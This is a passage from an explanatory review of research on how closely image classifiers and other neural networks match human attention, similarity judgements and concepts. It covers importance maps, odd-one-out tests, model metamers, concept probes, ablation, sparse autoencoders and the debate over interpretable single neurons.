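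Fel and colleagues then added a penalty to the usual cross-entropy loss when the most important regions on the network's map differed from those on the human map. Photographs without a human map counted only towards the cross-entropy loss. A vision transformer, a type of network without the convolutional network's built-in focus on neighbouring pixels, went from 28.7% to 72.6% agreement with people, and its accuracy on ImageNet rose by 4%. Two older convolutional networks also improved in both respects, while a third matched people much better but was hardly more accurate. For the two older networks, the same training recipe without the human maps only reproduced the published accuracy, so the maps probably caused their gains in accuracy.

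The training directly rewarded improvement in the maps, so that improvement is less impressive than it looks. A map also shows where in an image a network is sensitive, but not which features it uses there. A network whose map correctly highlights a cat's face could be responding to the whiskers or to the texture of the fur.

Another experiment avoids the first problem. The team showed 199 people photographs with between 1% and 100% of the most important pixels visible, and gave them 550 milliseconds to decide whether there was an animal. The networks did the same task. More accurate networks again tended to resemble people less. But as more pixels appeared, the retrained networks' answers improved at a rate closer to that of people, although they had not been trained to do this.

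*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) restates the trade-off between accuracy and resemblance to people, but it uses the same data, so it is not independent confirmation. How closely a network resembles people also depends on the test. ConvNeXt networks were among the worst at matching people's importance maps, yet they were much closer to people than the older ResNet-50 in Burgert and colleagues' shuffling test. A network can therefore resemble people in how it copes with damaged images without being sensitive to the same pixels.

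Fel and colleagues suggest that the most accurate networks may match people less closely because they exploit shortcuts in ImageNet. That would fit the evidence that some of the progress on ImageNet came from learning the quirks of its labelling procedure. But the vision transformer became more accurate on the same labels when it learned to use the regions people chose, so a network does not have to ignore those regions to achieve high accuracy on ImageNet.

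## How internal similarities compare with human similarity judgements

A network can use the same part of a photograph as a person does and still group the animal in it with different things. The network represents each photograph internally as a list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in space. Photographs with similar lists lie close together. Researchers compare the distances between these points with people's judgements of which things are alike, and call the degree of match representational alignment.

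### One odd-one-out trial

In the simplest comparison, a person sees three pictures and picks the one that fits least well with the other two, leaving the pair they find most alike. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish, but most vision models pick the cat because they give more weight to superficial features such as background colour and texture.

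A model's pick comes from a short calculation. Suppose each representation has only three numbers, with the invented values below. Real representations have hundreds or thousands of numbers, few of which have such a clear meaning.

| Picture | Furry animal | Sandy background | Dark background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Starfish | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The usual measure is cosine similarity. To compute it, we multiply the two lists number by number, add up the products, and divide by the product of the two lists' lengths. A list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Every list here has length √5, so we divide by √5 × √5 = 5.

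- Fox and starfish: (1×0 + 2×2 + 0×1) / 5 = 0.8
- Starfish and cat: (0×1 + 2×0 + 1×2) / 5 = 0.4
- Fox and cat: (1×1 + 2×0 + 0×2) / 5 = 0.2

The fox and the starfish are the closest pair, so the cat is the odd one out. The representation contains the information needed to give the human answer, but "furry animal" has too little weight. If we triple the first number in each list, the similarity between fox and cat rises to 0.69, the similarity between fox and starfish falls to 0.50, and the starfish becomes the odd one out. This is an example of a linear transformation, which can mix the numbers as well as reweight them. Researchers often fit one to human answers before they compare a model with people.

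Most of the human answers are about pictures from THINGS, a collection covering 1,854 kinds of object with ordinary names. People have completed about 4.7 million odd-one-out trials on these pictures, with about 12,000 people taking part. Some trials are easy, such as a cat, a dog and a candelabrum, while others, such as a knife, a table and a candelabrum, have no obvious answer. Because people disagree, even the best possible predictor would match a given person's answer only about 67% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

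### Comparing whole arrangements

Representational similarity analysis compares all the pairs in a collection at once.

1. For every pair of objects, calculate how far apart the network's two lists are.
2. Do the same for people. For THINGS, researchers have fitted a list of 66 numbers to each object that accounts for the odd-one-out answers.
3. Rank the pairs from most to least alike in each set, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings. It is 1 if the order is the same and around 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

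In the example, the network ranks fox and starfish first, starfish and cat second, and fox and cat last. If people rank fox and cat first, fox and starfish second, and starfish and cat last, the correlation is −0.5. All 1,854 objects form about 1.7 million pairs. Because the method compares only distances, the network's numbers don't need to correspond to the human ones.

### Training matters more than size

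More accurate classifiers do not reliably match human similarity judgements better. In *Human alignment of neural network representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) tested a wide range of networks on THINGS and found a correlation of only 0.10 between ImageNet accuracy and agreement with people's odd-one-out choices. Networks with more parameters did not match people's choices any better. Different architectures trained on the same objective matched them about equally well, although their ImageNet accuracy varied a lot.

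Copies of ResNet-50 trained on different objectives varied widely in how closely they matched human similarity judgements. Among networks that learn without labels, those that push apart their representations of different photographs matched human judgements better than those that only pull together their representations of altered copies of the same photograph, even though the second group did better on ImageNet. The same overall pattern appeared in two other datasets, in which people had arranged pictures on a screen by similarity.

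Training data also affected how well models matched human judgements. Models trained on captioned photographs, or on a much larger labelled collection than ImageNet, did better than those trained on ImageNet, though only consistently after a linear transformation. They then matched 60% to 61.5% of human choices. Results differed little across captioned collections ranging from 400 million to 6.6 billion images, so the researchers doubt that more data alone would close the remaining gap. Networks trained on EcoSet, which was designed to produce more human-like networks than ImageNet does, agreed with people less than networks trained on ImageNet.

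The finding about model size may apply only to similarity judgements. *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (2023) used representations to predict how people learn categories and rewards from pictures, and found that model size was one of several factors that affected how accurate the predictions were.

### Eight classes against a thousand

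Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, found that networks trained on coarser distinctions ended up with a more human arrangement of images. They replaced ImageNet's 1,000 categories with a handful of broad classes, mostly derived from the representations of an existing network such as CLIP. To get two classes, they split the photographs at the midpoint of the direction along which the representations varied most. Splitting along the next two directions as well gave eight. In CLIP, the first direction separates natural objects from manufactured ones, and the second separates big cats from fruit on branches.

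They then trained new networks from scratch on the same photographs, changing only the labels. On representational similarity analysis with THINGS, a network trained on eight classes matched people better than an otherwise identical one trained on 1,000. The advantage held for 82% of the objects and, on average, in every object group, including living things and clothing. Networks trained on broad classes with only 10,000 photographs scored higher than a 1,000-class network trained on about a million. The eight-class network also scored higher than every large pretrained model in the comparison, including CLIP and DINOv3.

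The classes taken from CLIP may have passed some of what it had learned to the new networks. An eight-way label carries at most three bits, but the boundaries between the classes reflected all of CLIP's training. Mehta and Bonner therefore also made eight classes by hand from three distinctions: natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor. A network trained on these still matched human judgements better than the 1,000-class network, though slightly less well than the one with classes from CLIP. With classes taken from the WordNet hierarchy, the advantage appeared only with ten or more classes. Classes based on raw pixel values produced networks that matched brain activity worse than an untrained network. Broad classes are therefore not enough, and their boundaries must also follow meaningful differences.

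The lead over the large pretrained models is less certain than the lead over the 1,000-class network. Mehta and Bonner did not test the lead over the large models for statistical significance, and those models differ in their data and training. The researchers also compared all the representations without a linear transformation, and applying one might have helped CLIP more than the small networks.

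### Why finer labels need not help

Cross-entropy loss helps explain this result. For a photograph labelled "cat", the loss depends only on the probability the network gives to "cat", not on how it divides the rest between "fox" and "teapot". Training therefore rewards the network for separating cats from foxes and teapots, but not for placing cats closer to foxes than to teapots. Cats and foxes may still end up closer together because both have fur. But foxes are also easier to mistake for cats, so training pushes those two apart more strongly.

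When cats and foxes share a broad label, training encourages the network to represent them similarly and to separate both from teapots. An odd-one-out trial with three different kinds of object tests these distances between categories. But broad labels don't train the network to tell a cat from a fox, which most classifiers need to do.

Ordinary models do worst at comparing broadly different things. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) collected new odd-one-out judgements, called Levels, to test different kinds of distinction separately. On trials about the boundaries between categories, classifiers and models trained to match photographs with their captions agreed with people's usual answer 82% to 94% of the time. Other models did worse, and one trained to write captions agreed 70% of the time. On trials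 with three broadly different things, the models' agreement ranged from 36% to 57%. A vision transformer trained as a classifier scored lowest, barely above guessing.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* also found that models generally matched people's judgements less well on broad similarities than on fine visual ones. Models that matched better on broad similarities tended to have features that people found easier to interpret.

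### Similarity that depends on context

How alike two things seem to people can depend on what else is in view, but comparing fixed distances assumes that it doesn't. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser et al., 2026) gives the example of pictures of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. A model given only these three picks the dog as the odd one out, since the other two are vehicles. A person who also has a picture of a deer in view picks the canoe, since the other two pictures contain animals.

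Born and colleagues made the similarity of two pictures depend on an extra context picture. If *x* and *y* are the lists for the two pictures, scaled to length 1, their ordinary cosine similarity is *x*ᵀ*y*, the sum of the products of corresponding entries. Born and colleagues used *x*ᵀ*Ay* instead, where *A* is a table of weights that a small added network calculates from the context picture. For example, a context picture of a deer can increase the weight of "contains an animal" and reduce the weight of "is a vehicle". DINOv2 matched people on 53.6% of held-out trials when unmodified, 59.0% with a fixed transformation and 65.7% with weights that changed with the context. Across six models, using the context improved on the fixed transformation by about 7 to 10 percentage points.

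The way the team built the trials may exaggerate the effect. In the original experiment, people saw eight pictures around a central one and chose the two most like it. Born and colleagues took the two chosen pictures and one the person had passed over, which they counted as the odd one out. But someone can think that a dog and a horse-drawn cart both resemble a deer without thinking they resemble each other. Part of the gain may therefore come from learning which pictures look like the central one. Judgements like the deer example also mean that no fixed arrangement of the pictures could match every human judgement.

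### Images that only the network finds equivalent

Comparisons based on ordinary photographs also miss much of what a network treats as similar. A network may give nearly the same list of numbers to a photograph of a cat and to an image in which nobody would see a cat. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues produced such images, which they call model metamers, in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023).

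1. They recorded the numbers that a natural photograph produced at one stage of a network.
2. They started again from an image of random noise.
3. They adjusted the noise, step by step, until it produced almost the same numbers at that stage.

Later stages use only the output of earlier ones, so they also respond almost identically to the two images, and the network assigns both to the same category. If people ignored the same differences as the network, they should recognise the metamer too.

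People sorted the metamers into 16 everyday categories. They recognised most of those made from early stages, but their accuracy fell for later stages and ended up near chance. Many of the late-stage images looked like noise. People's accuracy fell this way with metamers from all ten standard visual networks in the main experiments, and from two networks that recognise spoken words.

Networks trained without labels gave similar results, so the labels do not seem to be the cause. Networks trained on the repainted version of ImageNet, which makes them rely more on shape, produced metamers that were just as hard to recognise, so a preference for texture does not explain the difficulty either. Training on adversarial examples with their correct labels made the metamers considerably easier to recognise, but those from late stages remained much harder to recognise than natural photographs.

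Metamers are unlike anything in the training data, so a network's internal similarities between ordinary photographs could still match human judgements. But metamers show that the network ignores some differences that people do not ignore when they recognise a cat. They are the reverse of adversarial examples, because the network's answer stays the same after a change that makes the image unrecognisable to people.

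### Training on human similarity judgements

The usual objective does not reward a model for arranging images as people do, so researchers have tried to train models to do so. THINGS has few images by machine learning standards, and Lampinen and Greff explain that a large model trained on them directly soon overfits and loses many of its earlier skills. In a 2024 study, Muttenthaler and colleagues avoid this in three steps.

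1. They took SigLIP, a model trained on captioned photographs, and left it unchanged. They added a small linear transformation and fitted it to the human answers in THINGS. This is the teacher.
2. They grouped ImageNet photographs by the teacher's representations, drew sets of three from the groups, and recorded how likely the teacher thought each picture was to be the odd one out. This gave millions of simulated judgements about roughly a million photographs, a dataset they named AligNet.
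3. They trained other models, the students, to reproduce the teacher's probabilities.

On the broad trials in Levels, the students' scores rose to between 66% and 69%. People agreed with one another only 62% of the time, but the students could score higher because a majority answer is easier to predict than one person's. Before the training, a vision transformer placed lizards near some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds. Afterwards, it placed them near other animals. The models also became less certain on the trials that took people longer to answer. On the broad trials, the correlation between the models' uncertainty and people's response times rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

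The student models also improved at other tasks. Given one labelled example per category, they classified better than the original models in 32 of 40 comparisons. On natural photographs that models tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. The students learned from a teacher model's imitation of human judgements, but the tests used real people's answers and ordinary labels, so the gains are not just agreement with the teacher.

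Training on other human judgements can make classification worse. In *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?*, Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained models on NIGHTS, a dataset of people's judgements about which of two images looks more like a third. The three images show roughly the same subject but differ in pose, layout, colour or number of objects.

| Task | Effect of training on NIGHTS |
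|---|---|
| Counting objects | better on 35 of 36 measures |
| Finding the same item of clothing in another photograph | better for every model (for CLIP, the first result was right 8.6% of the time, up from 4.6%) |
| Outlining objects | better on 16 of 20 measures |
| Estimating depth | better on 27 of 36 measures |
| Classifying natural photographs | worse |
| Telling apart similar categories | worse |

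Sundaram and colleagues suggest an explanation for the last row. Two birds of different species may look almost identical, so training on visual similarity moves their representations closer together, even though the task is to distinguish the species.

Sundaram and colleagues also trained models on THINGS, which made them worse at counting and finding clothes. This doesn't necessarily conflict with AligNet, whose teacher also learned from THINGS, because Sundaram and colleagues trained on 13,900 sets of three pictures while the AligNet students trained on millions, and the two teams mostly tested different skills. A judgement that a fox is more like a cat than a starfish should help a model group animals, but it contains no information about how many foxes are in the picture. People judge similarity in several ways, and each suits different tasks, so "more human" is too vague a goal for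 training.

### Whether capable models converge

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that different models converge on a shared representation of reality as they become more capable. If the hypothesis is right and people have found the same representation, a sufficiently capable classifier might represent the world roughly as people do without any of this training.

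There is evidence that vision and language models organise concepts in similar ways. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) reviews studies that compare representations of text, images, sound and brain activity. In one study, researchers matched the categories in a vision model to the words in a language model using only the distances within each model, without any captioned pictures. With ten categories, they got up to 100% of the matches right. The same approach classified CIFAR-10 photographs with 51% accuracy without any labelled examples, compared with 10% for guessing. It could only work if both models placed "cat" and "dog" closer to each other than to "ship".

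Ramidi and Scharp accept that models share structure but reject the conclusion that it must reflect a fundamental level of reality. The structure could come from the methods that produce the representations, from the way human brains process information, or from conditions on Earth, since all the training data comes from people living here. Models trained on photographs and models trained on writing could agree because people produced both kinds of data.

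Representations can be similar across ten categories and still differ greatly elsewhere. Muttenthaler and colleagues' 2024 study found that models trained on different objectives had dissimilar arrangements, especially those trained as classifiers. The arrangements became much more alike only after the researchers trained the models on human-like judgements. The researchers also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model from 2025. It roughly matched or slightly outperformed the better vision models on Levels, but did clearly worse than the students. In Mehta and Bonner's comparison, a small network trained on eight classes matched people better than far more capable models did.

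Feather and colleagues found that when people could not recognise one network's metamers, other networks usually could not either. This suggests that each network is insensitive to some differences that people and other networks detect.

The evidence is fairly clear that greater capability has not been enough to make models' internal similarities match human similarity judgements, and that the choice of training objective has made a larger difference. These results are weaker evidence against the claim that models become more like one another as they improve, because none of them measures that.

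### When the best-fitting model is the wrong one

Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested whether a high similarity score identifies the network that works most like a person. They replaced the people with a network, so they knew which network the score should identify.

1. They fitted a linear transformation to each of 20 vision models, using 4.5 million human answers from THINGS.
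2. They picked one model and had it answer odd-one-out trials in place of people.
3. They fitted new transformations for all 20 original models to these simulated answers.
4. They checked whether the model that had produced the answers predicted new ones best.

People's answers vary, so Avitan and Golan made the simulated answers vary too. The probability that a model picks a picture as the odd one out is proportional to exp(*s*/*T*), where *s* is the similarity of the other two pictures and *T* controls how random the choice is. With the original similarities for the fox, starfish and cat, the model picks the cat 45% of the time if *T* is 1 and 84% of the time if *T* is 0.2. Avitan and Golan set *T* for each model so that its answers were about as predictable as human ones.

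With 100,000 trials, a large number for a psychology experiment, the best-fitting model was the one that had produced the answers less than half the time. With 4.2 million trials, this was still true less than 80% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. The errors were systematic, and one version of CLIP often fit best when another model had produced the answers. In a larger set of 30 models, the best-fitting model had the right general type of training (with labels, without labels or with captions) only 74% of the time.

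The transformation causes much of this problem. Tripling one number changed the invented network's answer about the fox to the human one, and a real transformation can adjust hundreds of thousands of numbers. It moves models that started out very different towards the same human pattern, which makes them hard to tell apart. The models that had to change most to fit the human data were the hardest to identify. Without the transformation, Avitan and Golan could identify the right model more reliably, but the models predicted human answers much less accurately.

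This affects some earlier results more than others. The models trained on captioned photographs reached 60% to 61.5% on THINGS after a transformation, so small differences between them are weak evidence of which is most like a person. Mehta and Bonner's main comparison avoids this problem because it did not fit the models to human answers. A study of real people is harder than the simulation in one respect, because none of the candidate models produced the people's answers.

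Avitan and Golan recommend testing models on pictures chosen to make the models disagree, which would distinguish them better than more trials of the usual kind. Even then, a network could represent foxes as similar to cats without using that similarity to classify either. To find out whether the network uses it, researchers have to alter the representation and see whether the classification changes.

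## Looking for human concepts inside a network

To find out whether a cat classifier contains the concept "whisker", we have to apply Freiesleben's two conditions to its parts, because neither its accuracy nor the distances between its representations can settle the question. The first condition, coactivation, is that some part of the network must respond when whiskers are visible. The second, functional role, is that removing or altering that part must change how whiskers affect the classifier's answer.

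Freiesleben's own example is addition. A part of a network represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds, and if the network can no longer do familiar sums without it. The functional role of whiskers is harder to specify because they are only one of several cues. Without the whisker part, the network should still recognise cats, but it should be less sure about a close-up of a muzzle. Its response to a cat seen from behind should barely change. Freiesleben expects most real cases to meet the conditions only approximately.

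### Network dissection

Network dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, tests for coactivation in convolutional networks one channel at a time. A channel is a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern at different positions, so its output is a rough map of where that pattern occurs in the photograph.

1. People mark the region that each concept covers in a collection of photographs, for example by outlining the whiskers.
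2. The network processes the photographs, and the researchers keep the positions where the channel's activation is highest.
3. They compare the active region with the marked region, using a measure called intersection over union:

overlap = area in both regions / area in at least one region

The channel counts as a detector for a concept if its overlap with that concept is above 0.04. Suppose the whiskers and the active region each cover 100 squares of the photograph. They need to share only 8 squares to pass, because together they then cover 192 squares, and 8 / 192 is just over 0.04.

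Bau and colleagues found channels that matched colours, textures, materials, scenes, parts and objects, with more of them in deeper and wider networks. When they replaced the channels with mixtures of channels, using a rotation that preserves all the information in the layer, the matches got worse. So single channels fit human concepts better than arbitrary combinations do, and the matches were not just chance.

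Freiesleben objects that the fit is still poor. Bau and colleagues do not justify their threshold of 0.04, and even the best examples they show have an overlap of only 0.30. In ResNet, the network with the most matches, only a small fraction of channels passed the threshold for any concept, and only about a quarter of the concepts matched any channel. Up to 37 channels matched "airplane".

A score of 0.30 is a little better than it sounds, since two regions of equal size reach it when they share 46% of their area. The maps in a network's later layers are also too coarse to trace something as thin as a whisker. But a threshold of 0.04 is too low to justify calling a channel a whisker detector. The 37 channels might each respond to a different part or view of an aeroplane, in which case no single channel represents "airplane".

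The method can also find only the concepts people have marked. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* points out that the method therefore equates matching a fixed list of concepts with being understandable. A channel could respond to something people would easily recognise that is not on the list.

### Concept activation vectors

A concept may be spread over many neurons, so Kim and colleagues (2018) looked for a direction in the network's internal space instead of a single unit. For whiskers, their method works like this:

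1. Collect photographs with visible whiskers and photographs without them.
2. Run both sets through the trained network and record the list of numbers, *h*, that each photograph produces at one layer.
3. Fit a logistic regression, a simple classifier that separates the two sets by calculating a weighted sum of the numbers in *h*.
4. Take the list of weights, *w*, as the concept activation vector. It points at right angles to the boundary between the sets, in the direction that leads most directly from "no whiskers" to "whiskers".
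5. Replace *h* with *h* + *εw*, where *ε* is a small number, and see whether the network's score for "cat" goes up or down.

To measure the influence on the whole category, one can repeat the last step for many cat photographs and calculate the share for which the score rises. A direction fitted to two random sets of photographs provides a baseline.

The method has produced some plausible results. Kim and colleagues found that networks relied on colours such as red to classify fire engines, and that one network associated aprons with women. Freiesleben takes such results as evidence that networks learn some human concepts. These results are not evidence that single neurons represent the concepts, because the direction for a concept usually involves many neurons.

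It is also hard to tell which concept the direction stands for. Photographs with visible whiskers mostly show animal faces up close, so the direction might stand for "muzzle" or "close-up" instead. A better set of comparison photographs, such as close-ups of animals without whiskers, would help. But the method can't find a concept that people don't have, because nobody could collect examples of it.

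Adding *w* to the network's numbers might also produce a list that no real photograph would. In *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, Freiesleben and König (2023) warn that many explanation methods test models on inputs unlike anything in their training data, where models that are equally accurate on ordinary data can disagree. The same concern applies to internal states created by adding *w*. If the "cat" score changes, the network is sensitive to that direction, but differences in whiskers might still not affect its answers to ordinary photographs.

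### Removing units

Ablation tests the functional role more directly. Researchers disable part of a network, for example by setting its output to zero, and measure how its answers change. Some of the researchers behind network dissection later did this with individual units. Freiesleben reports that removing units had little effect on overall accuracy, but that accuracy on particular categories fell by about 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case.

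Freiesleben infers that removing all 37 "airplane" channels would probably make ResNet only slightly worse at recognising aeroplanes. That does not follow from the average, because the channels may be redundant. Suppose three neurons respond to whiskers and the next layer needs only one of them to be active. Removing any one of them changes nothing, but removing all three stops the network from using whiskers as evidence. If removing single units has little effect, that is therefore good evidence that no single unit is the network's whisker concept, but weak evidence that the network ignores whiskers.

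Ordinary training can produce this kind of backup. Freiesleben and König point to dropout, a common technique that randomly switches off neurons during training so the network can't depend too much on any one of them. They write that disabling the "wing" neuron of a bird classifier changes its answers little or not at all. They also question why a classifier would develop human concepts. People share concepts partly because they have to communicate about the world, and they use them for many tasks, while a classifier has one task and no need to communicate.

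Other experiments tested whether networks benefit from units that respond mainly to one category. Freiesleben describes work by Leavitt and Morcos, who added a term to the training objective that could encourage or discourage such units. Discouraging them sometimes improved accuracy, and encouraging them reduced it. So a network can classify well without such units, although this doesn't show how often ordinary training produces them.

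A large effect would not be enough either, because disabling a neuron that helps to detect edges might make the network worse at recognising everything, teapots as well as cats. To show that a part plays the role of the concept of whiskers, the experiment has to change the network's answers where whiskers matter and leave the others mostly unchanged.

### Why readable information may go unused

A network can contain information about whiskers that has no effect on its answer. Suppose one layer produces two numbers, *a* and *b*. The value 2*a* − *b* is high for photographs with whiskers and low for the rest, so a probe can detect whiskers perfectly. The network then calculates its "cat" score as *a* + 2*b*. Adding 2 to *a* and subtracting 1 from *b* raises the whisker value by 5 but leaves the "cat" score unchanged.

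| Photograph | *a* | *b* | Whisker probe, 2*a* − *b* | "Cat" score, *a* + 2*b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whiskers hidden | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Whiskers visible | 3 | 0 | 6 | 3 |

The probe clearly separates the photographs, but their "cat" scores are the same. Moving along the probe's direction, by adding 2 to *a* and subtracting 1 from *b*, also leaves the score unchanged. The layer contains the information, but the next calculation cancels it out. Readable information also failed to determine the output in real models studied by Mallen and colleagues, where probes recovered correct answers while the models gave false ones.

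The information may also have nothing to do with what the network learned. The whiskers are in the original pixels, and even a network with random weights preserves a lot of what is in a photograph. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares this with a well-known 2009 demonstration in neuroscience, in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the people's emotions, because it ran many comparisons without correcting for chance.

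Méloux and colleagues warn that probes, and even methods that intervene on a network, can produce convincing explanations of networks that have never been trained. They recommend testing each finding against explicit alternatives. For example, a probe might detect whiskers equally well in the trained classifier and in an untrained copy. Its success would then reflect the photographs rather than what the classifier learned.

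### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers also began to doubt that neurons were the right parts to examine. The best-known example is a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Anthropic (2023) concluded from cases like this that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons was superposition, in which features overlap because there are more of them than neurons.

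A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate the overlapping features. It learns a large collection of directions and rebuilds each of the original network's lists of numbers from a few of them. For most of the models in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, it used 7,680 directions, ten times as many as the numbers in each list:

*h* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*₇₆₈₀*d*₇₆₈₀

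Here *h* is the list for one small patch of the photograph, *b* is a constant list, each *d* is a learned direction, and each *f* is the strength of that direction in the patch. At most 38 strengths can be above zero, so the autoencoder does best if each direction stands for something that occurs in many photographs. One direction might be active on whiskers. Unlike a concept activation vector, it could be learned without anyone first sorting photographs by whether they show whiskers.

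Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, describe sparse autoencoders as the default way to extract concepts from vision and language models. They also found that two models' concepts may not match one to one, even when one model's representations can be translated into the other's. For example, one network could have a direction for whiskers and the other a direction for the whole muzzle, even if each network's representation could be predicted from the other's.

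A whisker direction found this way still has to pass the ablation test. It is also part of an approximation to the network, and Méloux and colleagues list sparse autoencoders among the methods that can produce plausible explanations of random networks.

### The renewed case for single neurons

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers had given up on neurons too early. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find the circuit that first persuaded many people that superposition occurs. In that circuit, InceptionV1 seemed to spread a car feature over unrelated dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses the combination, and knows of no other published circuit in which later neurons recover a feature spread this way.

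The strongest evidence for image classifiers comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata added architectural improvements designed to help deep layers learn, but kept the network's size and training data the same. Between 99% and 100% of the neurons in that layer were then easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly understandable. Smaller versions had neurons for broader concepts, such as one car neuron where a larger version had several for different kinds of car.

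Cammarata calls this argument a working hypothesis. If it is right, much of the older evidence may reflect older architectures. Bau and colleagues studied networks from 2017 or earlier, so Freiesleben could be right about those and Cammarata about newer ones. But a neuron that is easy to interpret may meet only the coactivation condition, so we would still need to know whether disabling the whisker neurons changes the network's answers as it should.

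The other main result concerns the language model Qwen3-32B. Cammarata treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles" and estimates that about 90% of the poles have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. These shares depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what qualifies as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This history makes the connection understandable, but few people would have a concept that covers exactly these three.

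### Tests in language models

Several studies from 2026 test what neurons do as well as when they respond. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is a companion to Cammarata's essay. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the specialised parts of another Qwen model, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When they disabled a neuron and substituted activations simulated from its description, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage. This is better evidence of a functional role than a list of passages that activate the neuron. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

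*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what each neuron adds to a language model's output. One neuron helps to produce the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron seems to mix unrelated things when judged by the texts that activate it, but it has a single effect on the output, which concerns a word and not a person.

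In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This does not show how often a neuron contributes different concepts on different occasions. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that most of these neurons represent something related to the fact. So a model can spread information over many neurons and still have neurons that people can understand. Freiesleben's evidence from single removals does not rule this out.

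Their second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), reports that selected neurons can steer a model's behaviour about as well as methods that require training. This supports the claim that the neurons have the effects their descriptions suggest. The neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

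*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) directly compared a language model's neurons with sparse autoencoders and found that the neurons are as sparse a set of features. If so, describing a calculation in terms of neurons needn't involve many more parts than autoencoder features would, and it avoids adding a second, approximate model.

Even if each neuron has a clear job, an explanation of one answer may still involve too many neurons for anyone to follow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test of switching off weak activations on 23 open language models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. As models grew, the share of neurons needed for each token (a word or part of a word) fell, from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family. But the number needed rose, and the largest Gemma 3 model used about twenty times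 as many as the smallest.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how Anthropic's interpretability team shifted, during the year to December 2026, from trying to break networks down completely into understandable components to research that could help safety within 6 to 18 months. The team shifted partly because a complete account has proved difficult, and partly because monitoring models' internal activity becomes more urgent as they do more reasoning without writing it down. Google DeepMind's team had already announced a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). These decisions are not evidence that single neurons can't be understood, since a team could think that most neurons are understandable and still doubt that it can explain a whole model in time to be useful.

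The language results apply only partly to image classifiers. They show that a large network trained for prediction can have neurons with mostly clear functions, which weakens any general argument that neurons must have mixed ones. But in a language model, researchers can describe a neuron's effect by the words it makes more likely, such as "John". In a cat classifier, the only visible effect of either a whisker neuron or a fur-texture neuron might be a higher score for "cat", so researchers would have to vary the photographs to tell the two apart.

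### Whether better vision models are easier to understand

*Capability ≠ Interpretability*, a study from May 2026, tested how well people understand the features of six vision transformers. Two were classifiers trained with labels. The other four were foundation models, which developers train on large collections of images, with or without captions, for use in many tasks. The analysis used about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

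The researchers extracted features with sparse autoencoders and trained a simple ImageNet classifier on each model's representations. For each of 559 photographs, they selected the three features that seemed to contribute most to the classifier's answer. This made it more likely that people were judging features that affected the answer, not just ones that were easy to interpret.

For each feature, participants saw nine photographs that activated it strongly, maps showing where in each photograph it was active, and a synthetic image designed to activate it. In one experiment, they clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. In another, they described the feature in their own words.

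In earlier studies, people chose which of two photographs would activate a neuron, which they could sometimes do by elimination. When the researchers replaced the helpful examples in such a test with uninformative ones, people still chose correctly 60% of the time for one network and 54% for another. Having people click on a location instead avoids this problem.

The table gives the median scores for clicking and for how closely different people's descriptions agreed, along with people's average confidence.

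| Model | Training | Clicking (chance is 50) | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (smaller) | labels | 80.3 | 0.49 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | labels | 86.0 | 0.52 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | images alone | 71.0 | 0.43 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | images alone | 79.6 | 0.46 | 3.41 |
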